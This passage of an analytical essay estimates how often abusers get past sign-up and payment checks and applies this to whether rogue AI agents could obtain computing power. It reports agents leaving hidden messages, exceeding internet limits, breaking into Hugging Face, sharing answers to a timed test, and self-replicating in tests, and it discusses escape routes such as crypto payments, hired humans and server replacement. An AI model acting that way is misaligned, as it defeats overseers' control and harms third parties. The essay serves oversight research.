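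The table also shows that a perfect score on a small test gives little assurance against an offender who can try as often as the testers did. If a provider stops all 20 test applications, its porosity could still be 14%, and at that rate an offender who made 20 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of getting in at least once.

The country rankings in *Global Shell Games* have the same problem. Firms in eight countries never offered an anonymous company, but a country needed only 25 approaches to be ranked. No offers in 25 approaches is consistent with a true offer rate of up to 11%, which is higher than the international average.

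Similar attempts provide less information than the formula implies. A company may apply the same automatic rule to a hundred nearly identical applications, which then amount to little more than one test of that rule. Spreading the applications over many providers gives a better estimate of the average but very little information about each provider.

### How long access lasts

Testers can also measure how long a merchant account stays open by buying from the same seller repeatedly, as McCoy and colleagues did with pill sellers in *Priceless*. If testers buy once a week, they can date an account's closure to within a week without the bank's help.

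In that study, sellers who lost an account after a complaint could usually still take payments. But the study compared accounts with and without complaints, and brand owners chose which accounts to complain about. They may have concentrated on the largest sellers, who were also the best at replacing accounts. Researchers could avoid this problem by finding 200 accounts through test purchases, reporting a random half of them and continuing to buy from all 200 sellers.

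For *Falling Behind* (2019), NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence (StratCom) in Riga tested whether fake social media engagement stays online. Its researchers bought about 54,000 fake likes, comments, views and followers on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube, and about four in five were still online four weeks later. They also reported 100 of the fake accounts to the platforms, and 95 were still active three weeks afterwards.

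If the platforms continued to remove a fifth of the remaining fakes every four weeks, about half would be left after 12 weeks. But platforms may remove most of what they catch in the first few days, and the rest would then last much longer. Daily counts would distinguish between these two patterns. StratCom's purchases also began with engagement that sellers had already delivered, so they measure how well platforms remove fakes after delivery rather than how many fake accounts platforms block at registration.

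### Random audits

A provider can look for abusive accounts that got past its checks by auditing a random sample of its accounts, including ones that nobody has complained about. Trained staff examine each one far more closely than the normal checks do. Because the sample is random, the share of abusive accounts in it is an estimate of the share among all accounts.

In the earlier example, a provider blocked 98,000 attempts and later detected 1,000 passes. Suppose a million accounts opened in the same period remain open, and an audit of 2,000 of them finds that 20, or 1%, are abusive. That implies about 10,000 undetected passes, which brings total passes to 11,000. The detection probability is 9% and porosity is 10.1%. Accounting only for sampling error, porosity could be between about 7% and 14%. A larger sample would narrow this range.

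A larger sample would not correct mistakes by the staff who label the accounts. If they recognise only half the abusive accounts, the true number of undetected passes is about 20,000 and porosity is 17.6%. When abuse is rare, wrongly labelling even a small share of honest accounts as abusive can also greatly distort the estimate. If staff mislabel 0.5% of honest accounts this way, about 10 of the 20 accounts they found are honest, and porosity is 5.8%.

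The most familiar figure of this sort is Meta's estimate of the share of Facebook's monthly active users that are fake accounts. It shows why a rate is more useful than a count. Facebook disabled about 1.2 billion fake accounts in the last quarter of 2018 and 2.2 billion in the next. The increase came mostly from automated attempts to register huge numbers of accounts at once, and most of those accounts didn't last long enough to matter. The company estimated that about 5% of its active accounts were fake, but somebody who saw only the count might have thought that a much larger share were.

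Meta's estimate still doesn't measure porosity, because its denominator is active users rather than attempts to register. It also counts some harmless accounts, such as personal profiles that people create for a pet or a business. Labellers will probably recognise an account that sends spam under a stolen photograph. But an account may look genuine however long they study it if it has a believable invented identity and behaves like an ordinary user's, or if somebody is renting it from a real person. The published percentage leaves out any fakes good enough to fool the labellers, which are the ones that matter most when judging a capable adversary.

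Providers could measure how often reviewers miss criminal accounts by adding test accounts to the sample without telling the reviewers. If reviewers recognised 12 of 20 test accounts, the estimated recognition rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%. A correction based on this rate would be reliable only if the test accounts resembled real criminal accounts, and criminals may have methods that the provider's testers haven't thought of.

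An audit of the accounts open on a given date overrepresents long-lived ones. Ten accounts that last a day each are much less likely to appear in it than one that lasts a year. A provider that wants to know how many abusers get in should instead sample accounts as they open and follow them.

### Whether test applicants resemble criminals

The usual objection to undercover tests is that the testers aren't criminals. Professionals have practice, contacts and money, and they learn from refusals, whereas Findley and colleagues sent prepared emails and accepted the answers. This objection matters more when a provider passes the test than when it fails. If a clumsy stranger who raises several warning signs is offered an anonymous company, a professional can presumably do at least as well, but a professional might also get through where the stranger is refused.

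Testers aren't always less capable than criminals, though. GAO's investigators had studied the insurance marketplace for a decade and may have prepared better applications than an ordinary fraudster would. Porosity also depends on who is applying. Suppose 90% of abusive applications to a provider are crude and succeed 1% of the time, and 10% are skilled and succeed 40% of the time. Overall porosity is 4.9%, but testers as good as the skilled applicants would measure 40%. The 4.9% figure describes all the abusive applications the provider receives, while the 40% figure is more relevant to a capable newcomer, whether a person or an AI agent.

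Another objection is that the email experiments stopped too early. *Global Shell Games* recorded what firms offered by email, and the researchers never bought a company. Some firms that said they needed no documents may have asked for them once the customer was ready to pay, which would make the true share of firms a criminal could get past lower than reported. The experiment also counted a firm as compliant if it asked for certified ID, even if it couldn't have spotted a forgery, which would make the true share higher. The figures therefore show how many firms said they would skip the check. They don't measure how well the check works when a firm carries it out.

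Complete applications avoid the first problem, and GAO's tests show that investigators can then follow the accounts for months. But a provider has little to detect when an account isn't used to do anything wrong, as with the Twitter accounts that researchers bought and left unused. Researchers can't ethically commit fraud to measure how quickly a provider reacts, but with the provider's agreement they could send it realistic complaints about their own test accounts and time the response.

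Testers can also imitate offenders who adapt. A team could work with a fixed budget and be free to change its approach after each refusal, instead of making one attempt per identity. The test would measure how many attempts and how much money the team needed for its first success, which is closer to what a determined offender faces than an average success rate. It would be harder to repeat exactly, because the result would depend on the team's skill.

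### The missing test of cloud providers

There doesn't seem to be a well-known public experiment of this kind on companies that rent out cloud servers or GPUs, the processors that run most AI models. Some providers may test their own sign-up checks and keep the results private. Academics might have avoided the subject partly because applying under false names without permission would break the companies' terms and perhaps the law.

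A test with the providers' consent would be fairly simple to design. An independent team would submit applications with different risk profiles, including some from honest new customers for comparison. It would record how many accounts opened, how much computing power each could rent and how many were still open after 90 days. The staff who handle applications wouldn't know about the test. The main difficulty would be submitting enough applications. If ten providers refused all of 300 abusive applications, 30 at each, they would probably be letting in less than 1% of such applications on average, but any one of them could still be letting in more than 9%.

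## Records of AI agents' own misconduct

No public test of cloud providers exists, but what AI agents have already done is some evidence of what they could do. Since late 2025, companies and outside researchers have published many reports of agents breaking into systems or acting in ways their developers didn't intend. Some include material that crime researchers rarely get, such as the agent's full instructions or a log of its steps. But the reports cover only cases that somebody noticed, and few of these agents had to open an account or pay for a server.

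### What AI companies can see

In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that it had detected two months earlier. It said a hacking group sponsored by the Chinese government had used its Claude models to automate much of an attempt to steal sensitive information from around 30 organisations (Murray, 2025, *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*). The company estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Some experts took the report as a warning of what was coming, while others questioned it. Outsiders cannot easily check the estimate because Anthropic holds the logs. The estimate also depends on how the work is counted, since a human decision about whom to attack may matter more than a thousand automatic scans.

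A company that runs a model on its own servers can see what users ask it to do, so it has evidence that no victim could supply. GBH (2025) reported in June that OpenAI had found Chinese propagandists using ChatGPT to write social media posts and performance reviews about that work for their bosses. Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, said the company was seeing a growing range of covert operations from China. The growth may well be real, but better detection could produce the same trend.

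Outsiders also find some of the misuse. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert quoted by The National (2026), wrote that he and others had notified OpenAI of North Korean hackers abusing ChatGPT, but he didn't say whether OpenAI already knew. Mandiant publishes the share of intrusions that the victim found first, and AI companies could publish the share of misuse cases that they found first. If outsiders were first to notice a large share, the companies' own monitoring would probably be missing many other cases.

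A company cannot monitor misuse of open-weight models, because anyone can download them and run them on their own computer. Its threat reports can therefore be misleading about trends. Suppose criminals misuse a company's hosted models 1,000 times in one year and the company detects 30% of the cases. The next year, half of this misuse moves to open-weight models, which criminals also misuse another 1,000 times. The company now detects 40% of the 500 cases left on its hosted models, so it reports 200 cases, down from 300, although total misuse has doubled to 2,000.

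The espionage group needed an account to use Claude, either its own or somebody else's, so it may have gotten past Anthropic's sign-up checks. But one case is not enough to estimate how often criminals do this.

### An agent that ran on other people's models

In October 2026 the security company Symantec described a malicious agent designed to run on AI models that other people had left exposed to the internet. That summer the agent's operators had sent their full instructions to a Symantec honeypot that imitated an unprotected AI service, apparently expecting a real model to carry them out. The instructions told the model to find new targets, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency. According to Symantec, the agent could take up to 100,000 actions without human approval and had about 74 tools (Poireault, 2026, *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models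 for Autonomous Attacks*).

The instructions show what the operators wanted but not what they achieved. The 100,000 figure is a limit, not a count of attacks, and the honeypot didn't run any of the tools. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that most of the more than 127,000 requests the honeypot logged came from people or programs searching for exposed models, trying stolen access keys or looking for configuration files. The total therefore doesn't mean that thousands of agents visited the honeypot.

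Other decoys have attracted similar traffic. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes a fake AI server that received over 113,000 requests in a month, only 23% of which were aimed at finding or exploiting AI models and agents. The security company GreyNoise recorded over 91,000 attack sessions on its honeypots between October 2025 and January 2026. According to SecurityWeek, GreyNoise believed security researchers or bug hunters ran one of the two campaigns it identified.

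Even when an AI model is clearly involved, the record may not show how independently it acted. Zenity Labs caught attackers trying to run hacking tools on exposed models. In one case, somebody repeatedly told the model to try again, which suggested that a person was directing the attack.

The agent in Symantec's case was designed to avoid compute checks. Symantec's researchers pointed out that running on a stranger's model makes the victim pay and lets the operators avoid the account bans a provider might impose. Sysdig, a cloud security company, cites a count of about 175,000 exposed servers in more than 130 countries running Ollama, a program for hosting AI models. In June 2026, Sysdig observed an attacker using exposed models to direct an automated hacking tool.

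The mining software would have avoided some payment checks too. Miners receive cryptocurrency directly, without a bank or merchant account, and may not face a know-your-customer check until they exchange it for ordinary money. Even a hosting company with perfect sign-up checks might never encounter this agent.

### Honeypots that try to recognise AI agents

An ordinary honeypot records an attack without showing whether a person, a simple script or an AI agent is behind it. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, built a honeypot to tell these apart. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes its decoy servers, which appeared to allow remote logins. The researchers placed them at ten internet addresses in various countries and gave some of them sensitive-sounding names.

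The decoy's login message, files and replies to commands contain instructions addressed to an AI model, for example to answer a simple question. A language model may follow them, but an ordinary script can't. A person could also follow them, so the researchers also measured how quickly the visitor responded. They took a typical response time of about 1.7 seconds or less as a sign of a machine, because people need several seconds to read and type.

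Reworr and Volkov tested the planted instruction on agents they had built with OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The best version worked every time, and the agents responded in 1.2 seconds on average. Asking the agents to reveal their original instructions, which would have been stronger evidence of what they were, worked in only 40% of attempts.

In about three months, the public decoys recorded 8,130,731 interactions and eight suspected agents. Some of the eight may have been people. In one session, the visitor followed the planted instruction but averaged 5.9 seconds between commands, so the researchers thought a human was probably typing.

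As of December 2025, the most recent count available, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* dashboard had recorded 16,629,593 interactions. Fourteen had passed the first test, and three of those had also passed the timing test. The dashboard counts the fourteen as 14 potential agents, but its list of origins shows that they came from seven internet addresses. Two of those addresses, which account for six of the attempts, are close to each other, so there may have been fewer than seven operators.

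Dividing 14 by the number of interactions gives less than one in a million. The number of interactions is a poor denominator, because a single simple script can produce a huge number of them. The ten busiest addresses account for about 5% of the total.

The method also misses some agents. It would classify a model trained to ignore instructions in the text it reads as a script, and one that reasoned for ten seconds before each command as a person. But agents could have been responsible for even 1% of interactions only if the first test had missed more than 99.99% of theirs.

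AI agents were therefore probably rare among the attackers that tried these decoys up to late 2025. The same may not be true of other targets. Simple scripts can try passwords on millions of servers for almost nothing, while each step an AI agent takes costs somebody money, so operators may prefer to use agents on targets they have already chosen. The count also ended before most of the incidents that made AI agents notorious in 2026.

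Later projects have used other signs of AI agents. A web honeypot summarised by daily.dev recorded 58 requests in 19 minutes from one address on Tor, a network that hides where users are. The visitor changed tools and strategy along the way and picked up fake passwords that the researcher had hidden in the page's code. This looks like an agent, but it is one session and the researcher could not independently confirm it. The requests came about 20 seconds apart on average, which would look slow by Palisade's standard, although they came in bursts.

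Another approach is to ask visitors to identify themselves. *Prompt Injection Experiment (2026)* used a website with text, invisible to people, that asked AI agents to contact a logging page and give their names. Over 11 days in April, the page logged 59 requests, 11 of which were tests. An agent that answers may be doing research for its user, so this method counts agents in general, not malicious ones. Agents also cannot always identify themselves correctly, as a group of agents on Tencent's cloud showed later that year.

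### The Hugging Face chronology

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an internal test of their hacking abilities. Investigators could reconstruct what happened from OpenAI's logs, so this case is unusually good for comparing when misconduct began with when anybody noticed. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), except for the date of the June alert, which comes from the company's technical report, as cited in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026).

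| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first known message for other agents |
| Late May | An internal team notices such messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff decide not to stop the test |
| 4 July | The agents' activity causes an outage in an internal service |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident |
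| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service, and the agents start leaving messages again |
| 10–12 July | The agents gain access to Hugging Face's systems and extend it |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has detected an intrusion |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own investigation with the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

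How long the agents went undetected depends on what counts as detection. An internal team saw some of the activity in late May, about two weeks after the first message. The June alert came 46 days after that message, and the investigation that uncovered the whole episode began after 68 days. An analyst could defend using any of the three as the dwell time. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. A detection probability that counted the late-May sighting as a success would therefore overstate how well the company could respond.

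Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days. It said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the attack from start to finish. But it hadn't determined which model was involved, or whether the attackers were using a company's hosted model or an open-weight one, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack on 16 July without realising that its own agents were responsible.

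If OpenAI had never made the connection, the case would probably have been recorded as an attack by unknown criminals using AI. It would then have been wrongly included in counts of criminals' agents and left out of counts of agents that had escaped their developers' control. Victims' records can show that an attack took place, but they may not show whether a person ordered it.

Outside investigators saw only part of the episode. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine events between 7 and 13 July. A record limited to that week would leave out the eight weeks that followed the first message in May.

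Searches of public websites have also turned up agent activity that the first investigators missed. In early September, Reuters reported that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki to exchange answers to a timed test. Within about a week, volunteers were finding more sites where agents had gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Researchers believed that these agents were separate from the ones that attacked Hugging Face. Cormac Slade Byrd, one of the original researchers, told Fortune that the new evidence pointed to activity before and after the period first covered. The known total grew because people kept searching, as happened with the blockchain firms' estimates of criminal money.

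The same may be true of the number of companies involved. In the weeks after the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during testing, as Sabin notes. OpenAI's announcement gave other companies a strong reason to search their logs, so a run of disclosures in one summer is weak evidence that such incidents had become more common.

### The fleet on Tencent's cloud

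In the next large case, between 28 September and 8 October 2026, agents running on the cloud platform of the Chinese company Tencent made more than 2,600 attempts to get data from Amap, a map service owned by Alibaba. They were trying to answer harmless questions, such as which entrance to a zoo most visitors use. The case came to light because the agents sent web addresses to urlquery.net, a service that checks pages for security problems and publishes the results.

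*We found a Chinese agent fleet* (Perez, Elasky and colleagues, 2026) described the pattern on 4 October, while the agents were still running. The scanner's log contained 20 reports on Amap pages on 28 September, all about the Summer Palace in Beijing. There were only four on 3 October, but 1,810 the next day, covering 213 places. That day's reports equal about 70% of the total the researchers eventually counted. If the agents had continued at four a day, they would have left about 44 reports in 11 days, and perhaps nobody would have noticed.

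The researchers also had a reason to look in this log because another group, Transluce, had already identified the scanner in a disclosure about agent activity. Similar agents that used a service without a public log could easily have gone unnoticed. The 2,600 attempts are those the researchers could find traces of, and Amap's own records might give a different number.

Perez and colleagues estimated that four to eight runs were usually active at once on 4 October, with a peak of 14, so the 2,600 attempts should not be read as 2,600 separate agents. Relying on the labels in the reports would also have led a researcher to blame the wrong company. Perez and colleagues found 211 reports labelled "claude", but concluded from the code that the agents were almost certainly not using Anthropic's model.

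The investigation may have affected the agents' behaviour. In *We found a Chinese fleet*, Eicher, Elasky and colleagues (2026) say that a message left by one agent seemed to show that the agents had learned of the preliminary report. The researchers then added hidden text to the report inviting the agents to get in touch, and several did. Evidence from after 4 October therefore comes from agents that may have known somebody was watching.

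Eicher and colleagues point out that in every earlier public case attributed to a particular AI company, the company was American. This could be because American companies' agents misbehaved more often, because those companies disclosed more, or because researchers had mostly searched services that American companies' agents used. One Chinese case isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

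### Whether the agents barely hid

Agents in the known cases did little to conceal themselves. The Tencent fleet left traces in a public log, and the activity of OpenAI's agents caused an outage. ThePrint argues that AI systems acting on their own lack stealth. If that were true of agents in general, the number of unnoticed cases might be small.

Because of detection bias, the known cases can't show that quiet groups of agents are rare. Suppose researchers find half of all noisy groups but only 2% of quiet ones, and they have found ten noisy groups and no quiet ones. There were probably about 20 noisy groups in total, but there could have been as many as 148 quiet ones, because even then researchers would have a 5% chance of finding none.

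An experiment is better evidence because the researchers choose the agent before they know how it will behave. According to ThePrint, researchers at the security company Sophos ran an OpenClaw agent in a closed internal network. The agent did impressive things, but in full view. This supports the claim that agents don't hide by default, at least for that tool. It doesn't show what an agent would do if its operator told it to stay hidden or if it had learned that being noticed led to a shutdown.

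Agents that don't hide can also keep operating for a long time. OpenAI's agents left messages on the company's own systems for weeks, and two early warnings failed to stop them. Such messages are easy to find once somebody knows to look for them, but we can infer little from that about how likely anyone is to look.

An agent that looks like an ordinary user may not need to hide. A study of 30 AI agents, described by Gizmodo, found that 21 didn't disclose to users or third parties that they were AI, so people mistake most agent activity for human traffic. The fleet on Tencent's cloud stood out because it sent hundreds of similar requests to one service.

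### Computing power the agents didn't have to buy

OpenAI's agents ran on computers that OpenAI had provided for training and testing, so they did not need to rent a server, open a bank account or pass an identity check to keep running. Some of them misused other companies' systems. Those cases show how well the systems resisted intrusion, but they provide little evidence about whether a hosting company would have accepted an agent as a new customer or how long the account would have lasted.

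The case of the fleet on Tencent's cloud is slightly less clear. Its code ran in a Tencent testing environment, and *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'* (Amir, 2026) reports that Tencent admitted it had been testing the agents. *Invisible website text made a rogue AI fleet on Tencent Cloud reach* (Udinmwen, 2026) says Tencent blamed third-party AI testing. If Tencent was running its own agents, nobody had to get past a sign-up check. If an outside customer was involved, that customer presumably opened and paid for the account before the agents started work.

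## Which conclusions about AI agents the evidence can carry

No public record clearly shows an AI agent signing up with an outside hosting company under false pretences, so the case that agents could do it rests mainly on the record of human criminals. The argument that agents could get past the checks because criminals do contains five claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Effect of detection bias | Effect of survivorship bias |
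|---|---|---|---|
| Some abusers get through | One well-documented case | Hides other cases but can't undo a known one | None |
| A given share of attempts succeed | Counts of passes and refusals | Share looks too low if undetected passes are missing | Share looks too high if refusals are missing |
| Access lasts | Opening and closing dates for a complete set of accounts | Access looks too short, because the best-hidden accounts are missing | Access looks too long if the sample covers only operators who survived earlier takedowns |
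| Access is enough to run a large AI model | How much computing power each abuser obtained | Unclear, though large rentals probably attract more attention | Omits abusers who asked for large machines and were refused |
| Agents would do as well as criminals | Tests in which both face the same check | Known agents are mostly those that barely hid | Known criminals are mostly those who had what the check required |

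Human criminals have got past both compute and payment checks. Pill sellers had merchant accounts, and MaxiDed's merchants rented servers from hundreds of ordinary companies on behalf of abusers. More cases like these would not show how often criminals succeed, because that also requires a count of refusals, which no cloud provider or crypto exchange seems to have published.

### How fast an agent would have to replace lost servers

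An agent that supported itself would need lasting access, not just one account. According to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the agent must earn at least as much as it spends on computing, tools, transaction fees and failed attempts, and start new copies of itself faster than people shut the old ones down.

Whether an agent can meet the second condition depends partly on porosity. Suppose each copy runs on its own account and accounts last two weeks on average. Each copy then has to produce at least one replacement in that time, which takes about 25 applications a week at a porosity of 2% and one a week at 50%.

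Even an agent that replaces its copies fast enough can die out through bad luck. In the simplest model, where copies start and stop independently at constant rates, the chance that one copy's line dies out is the shutdown rate divided by the start rate. If new copies start twice as often as old ones stop, that chance is 50%. Starting with ten copies reduces it to 0.1%, but only if nobody can use one copy to find the others. After researchers worked out the patterns in accounts that merchants had registered, Twitter disabled about 95% of them.

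There is little evidence on how much AI agents earn. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 a week. The difference would be a surplus of about $32, but the two figures come from different systems, and the $200 comes from a LinkedIn post. Survivorship bias is a problem here again, because people whose agents lost money have less reason to post about it. The blog money also came through a platform, which presumably paid it to a person's account.

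The same paper cites a 2025 benchmark result in which leading agents completed only 2.5% of freelance projects. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the result is a poor guide to what they could earn now.

### Small servers and large models

A virtual server at $30 a month can run a shop for counterfeit pills but not a large AI model. According to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026), some of the most advanced models may have more than 5 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. At one byte per parameter, a model with 5 trillion parameters takes up 5,000 gigabytes. A server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs can hold 640 gigabytes, so an agent would need eight of these servers just to load one copy. Evidence that criminals can easily rent small servers doesn't show that a stranger could rent eight large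 ones and keep them for months.

The agent might use a smaller model instead. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic report that a model with 9 billion parameters got AI software running on eight of nine types of hardware. In another of the company's tests, a model with 26 billion parameters ran slowly when split across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. At the same ratio, a model with 5 trillion parameters would need about 2,900 boxes.

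Anthropic also tested whether models could spread by themselves through a simulated network of eight machines. Of the open-weight models, only GLM-5.2, a fairly large Chinese one, completed every step, reaching all eight machines in four of five trials. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to catch up by the end of 2026, although they thought such a program would take days to double in number. Nolan reports that Gregory Kurtzer, head of the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers had told the programs to spread and had left the target machines without passwords.

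That objection weakens the forecast but doesn't rule out the possibility. An agent that spread through other people's devices would not have to pass a sign-up check, just like the agent Symantec described.

An agent could also pay to use a model that somebody else runs, and Qu and colleagues point to services that sell such access for cryptocurrency. The agent would then need only a small server of its own, much as a criminal does. But the company running the model could see the agent's requests and cut it off, so this would replace one chokepoint with another.

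Large servers may be easier to find than they were when GPUs were scarcer. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cites brokers who arrange these rentals. Buyers who use a broker may face different checks from customers of a large cloud company, and nobody seems to have measured how easy those checks are to get past.

### Faces, documents, accomplices and prison

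Even a good estimate of how often criminals pass a check could be badly wrong for AI agents. Many identity checks compare a photograph of the applicant with an official document. A human offender has a face and usually a genuine document, and may know someone willing to lend theirs, whereas an agent has to fake or steal both or find a person to supply them.

Human helpers could remove much of this disadvantage. Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a platform where agents can already hire people for tasks in the physical world. When a real person applies in their own name, the provider checks that person, so the agent's skill at forging documents no longer matters.

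Finding such a person carries risks, though. Suppose one person in 50 agrees to help and the provider accepts 80% of those who do. The agent then has to approach about 63 people for each account. If each approach has a 1% chance of leading to a report, 63 approaches have a 47% chance of leading to at least one. A helper might also keep the money or talk to the police. Human criminals run the same risks, but some can ask friends and relatives before they turn to strangers.

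Agents have a clear advantage in the number of attempts they can make, because filling in a form takes an agent very little effort and a thousand copies can apply at once. But extra attempts help much less when they are not independent, and copies of one model may all use the same method. A provider that learns to reject that method would then reject every copy. Criminals with different habits and documents may be harder to reject as a group.

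Fear of prison keeps some people from trying to deceive a bank and makes others careful. An AI agent cannot go to prison, so it might try where a person wouldn't, but it might also make less effort to hide. The people and companies behind an agent can still face legal penalties. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) describes a debate in the United States over whether existing computer crime law, consumer protection rules or new legislation should make AI companies liable for what their agents do. Liability could lead developers to contain their agents better, though it would have little effect on an agent whose operator nobody can identify.

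### RepliBench and later tests

Tests of AI models show researchers every attempt, including the failures, while crime records usually do not. The best-known set of such tests is *RepliBench*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute introduced in April 2025. It covers the abilities a model would need to copy itself across the internet without human help: getting its own weights, installing them on new machines, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping its access.

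One task required the model to sign up for an Amazon Web Services account, with simulated email and text-message verification. Another required it to produce a fake identity card and a matching selfie that could pass a simple KYC check. The seven models in the study were good at using compute providers' websites, choosing servers of a suitable size and handling cryptocurrency, but they failed the identity check completely. Many produced crude cards by trying to draw them from scratch with basic graphics software.

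The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but the score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. A model that succeeds on only 6.7% of independent attempts would score 50%. This measure suits an agent that can retry freely, but it overstates the agent's chances at a provider that recognises returning applicants.

The failure on the identity check is now mainly of historical interest, because better image generators came out soon after the tests and the AI Security Institute expected scores on that task to rise substantially. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gives newer results for 11 of the 20 groups of tasks. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. These figures are average success rates, whereas the earlier scores used the best of ten attempts, so the two are not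 directly comparable. Models were still best at obtaining computing power and money, and weakest at installing copies and keeping access.

The December report has no separate figure for the identity check. The overall rise makes improvement on that task likely, but it can't show how often a current model would pass a real provider's check. Even a perfect score couldn't show this, because the institute simulated outside services where it could, and a real provider might look at things the simulation left out, such as the payment card's history. Simulation can also make scores too low, because some models noticed it and refused to continue, and those refusals count as failures even though they aren't evidence of inability.

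More recent experiments have mostly skipped the purchase. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), agents broke into test machines and set up copies of a model there. The success rate rose from 6% to 81% within a year, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* cites other researchers who argue that an agent's persistence and access to tools and networks matter much more than its ability to make a copy. The 81% figure is strong evidence of hacking skill against those targets, but not of how a hosting company would treat the agent as a customer.

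Future tests may be even further removed from real providers. The AI Security Institute tightened the limits on agents' internet access after agents acted against real people during one of its cyber tests (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). This was a reasonable precaution, but it makes a test against a real sign-up page less likely unless the provider agrees to take part.

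### Whether anyone could stop an agent from buying computing power

Some AI safety researchers think the purchase of computing power would be a good point to stop a rogue agent. They accept that preventing an agent from stealing money online is hard. But a group of agents that does a lot of work needs a lot of GPUs, and a customer that large is easier to notice.

Others reply that many companies rent out GPUs with hardly any identity checks, that agents could recruit people to buy equipment for them, and that a few countries with lax rules would be enough. One person in this debate had recently rented three servers with eight GPUs each without an identity check. If that is typical of some companies, close to 100% of would-be renters who can pay get through there. But people who take this view have also conceded that the world could keep rogue agents out of most of the GPU supply.

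The disagreement is therefore mainly about small operations, and it depends on whether finding some accounts leads investigators to the rest. Suppose an agent runs as 100 separate groups, each with its own accounts and a 10% chance of discovery in a given month. Providers would find about ten groups in the first month and would have a 99.997% chance of finding at least one. If one discovery leads investigators to all the other groups, the whole operation is almost certain to end within a month. If discoveries lead to no other groups, about 90 remain and have only about ten to replace. People who think purchases are easy to stop assume something close to the first outcome, and those who disagree assume something close to the second.

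Payment was a bottleneck for pill sellers and booters, but this is weaker evidence about AI agents than it seems. They had to persuade a bank or PayPal to accept them as merchants so that they could collect money from the public. An agent renting a server is a customer, as MaxiDed's clients were, and those clients could pay with bitcoin and many other methods.

Cryptocurrency would let an agent hold money without a bank's approval. In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, Marino and Juels (2025) describe banks as a chokepoint where governments can freeze accounts or halt payments, and explain that blockchains have no equivalent. Control is still possible where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money or goods, although users can look for exchanges that enforce the rules badly. The issuers of some stablecoins, which track the value of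 a currency such as the dollar, can also freeze funds.

Some systems for automatic purchases already work. *Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes x402, a protocol that lets an agent pay for computing resources without a person authorising each payment. In early 2026, x402 had some early adopters, and a similar system from the payments companies Stripe and Tempo was in live use. Other protocols often mentioned alongside them were still proposals.

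Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) give the strongest warning in their academic survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*. They say that combining agents with decentralised systems and cryptocurrency could create "unstoppable autonomous agents". They list this as a danger to study and call for research into which threats are realistic. Juels edited the survey and co-wrote the earlier paper, so the two warnings are not independent.

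An AI agent can be stopped even if nobody can freeze its wallet. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent with plenty of money still stops when somebody shuts down the only machine it runs on. To be unstoppable, it would have to keep renting machines from owners who don't notice it or don't care. The warning therefore depends on agents getting past checks and staying undetected, or on providers knowingly tolerating them, and evidence about wallets can't establish either.

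Crypto payments could also make it harder to count how often agents get past checks. Marino and Juels note that an observer may be unable to tell whether a person or an agent controls a blockchain address, so an analyst might attribute an agent's payment to human crime even though the payment is public. Searching old records can sometimes correct such gaps. Anthropic learned that its models had broken into three organisations only after it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). A hosting company has no comparable record of what its customers' agents were thinking or trying to do.

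In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to stop companies from using rented servers to get around restrictions on exporting AI chips, as Haslam (2026) reports in *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*. The rule is aimed at Chinese firms, not rogue agents, but it could still lead providers to check customers more closely. However, the shell-company experiments found that official ratings of countries' rules were a poor guide to how firms behaved.

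Qu and colleagues conclude that centralised control "affects prevalence, not existence". That is probably right, since one lax provider is enough for an agent to exist. But an agent that gets one server and loses it two weeks later also exists, and it is a much smaller problem than one that can replace its servers indefinitely.

### Working through a high and a low detection probability

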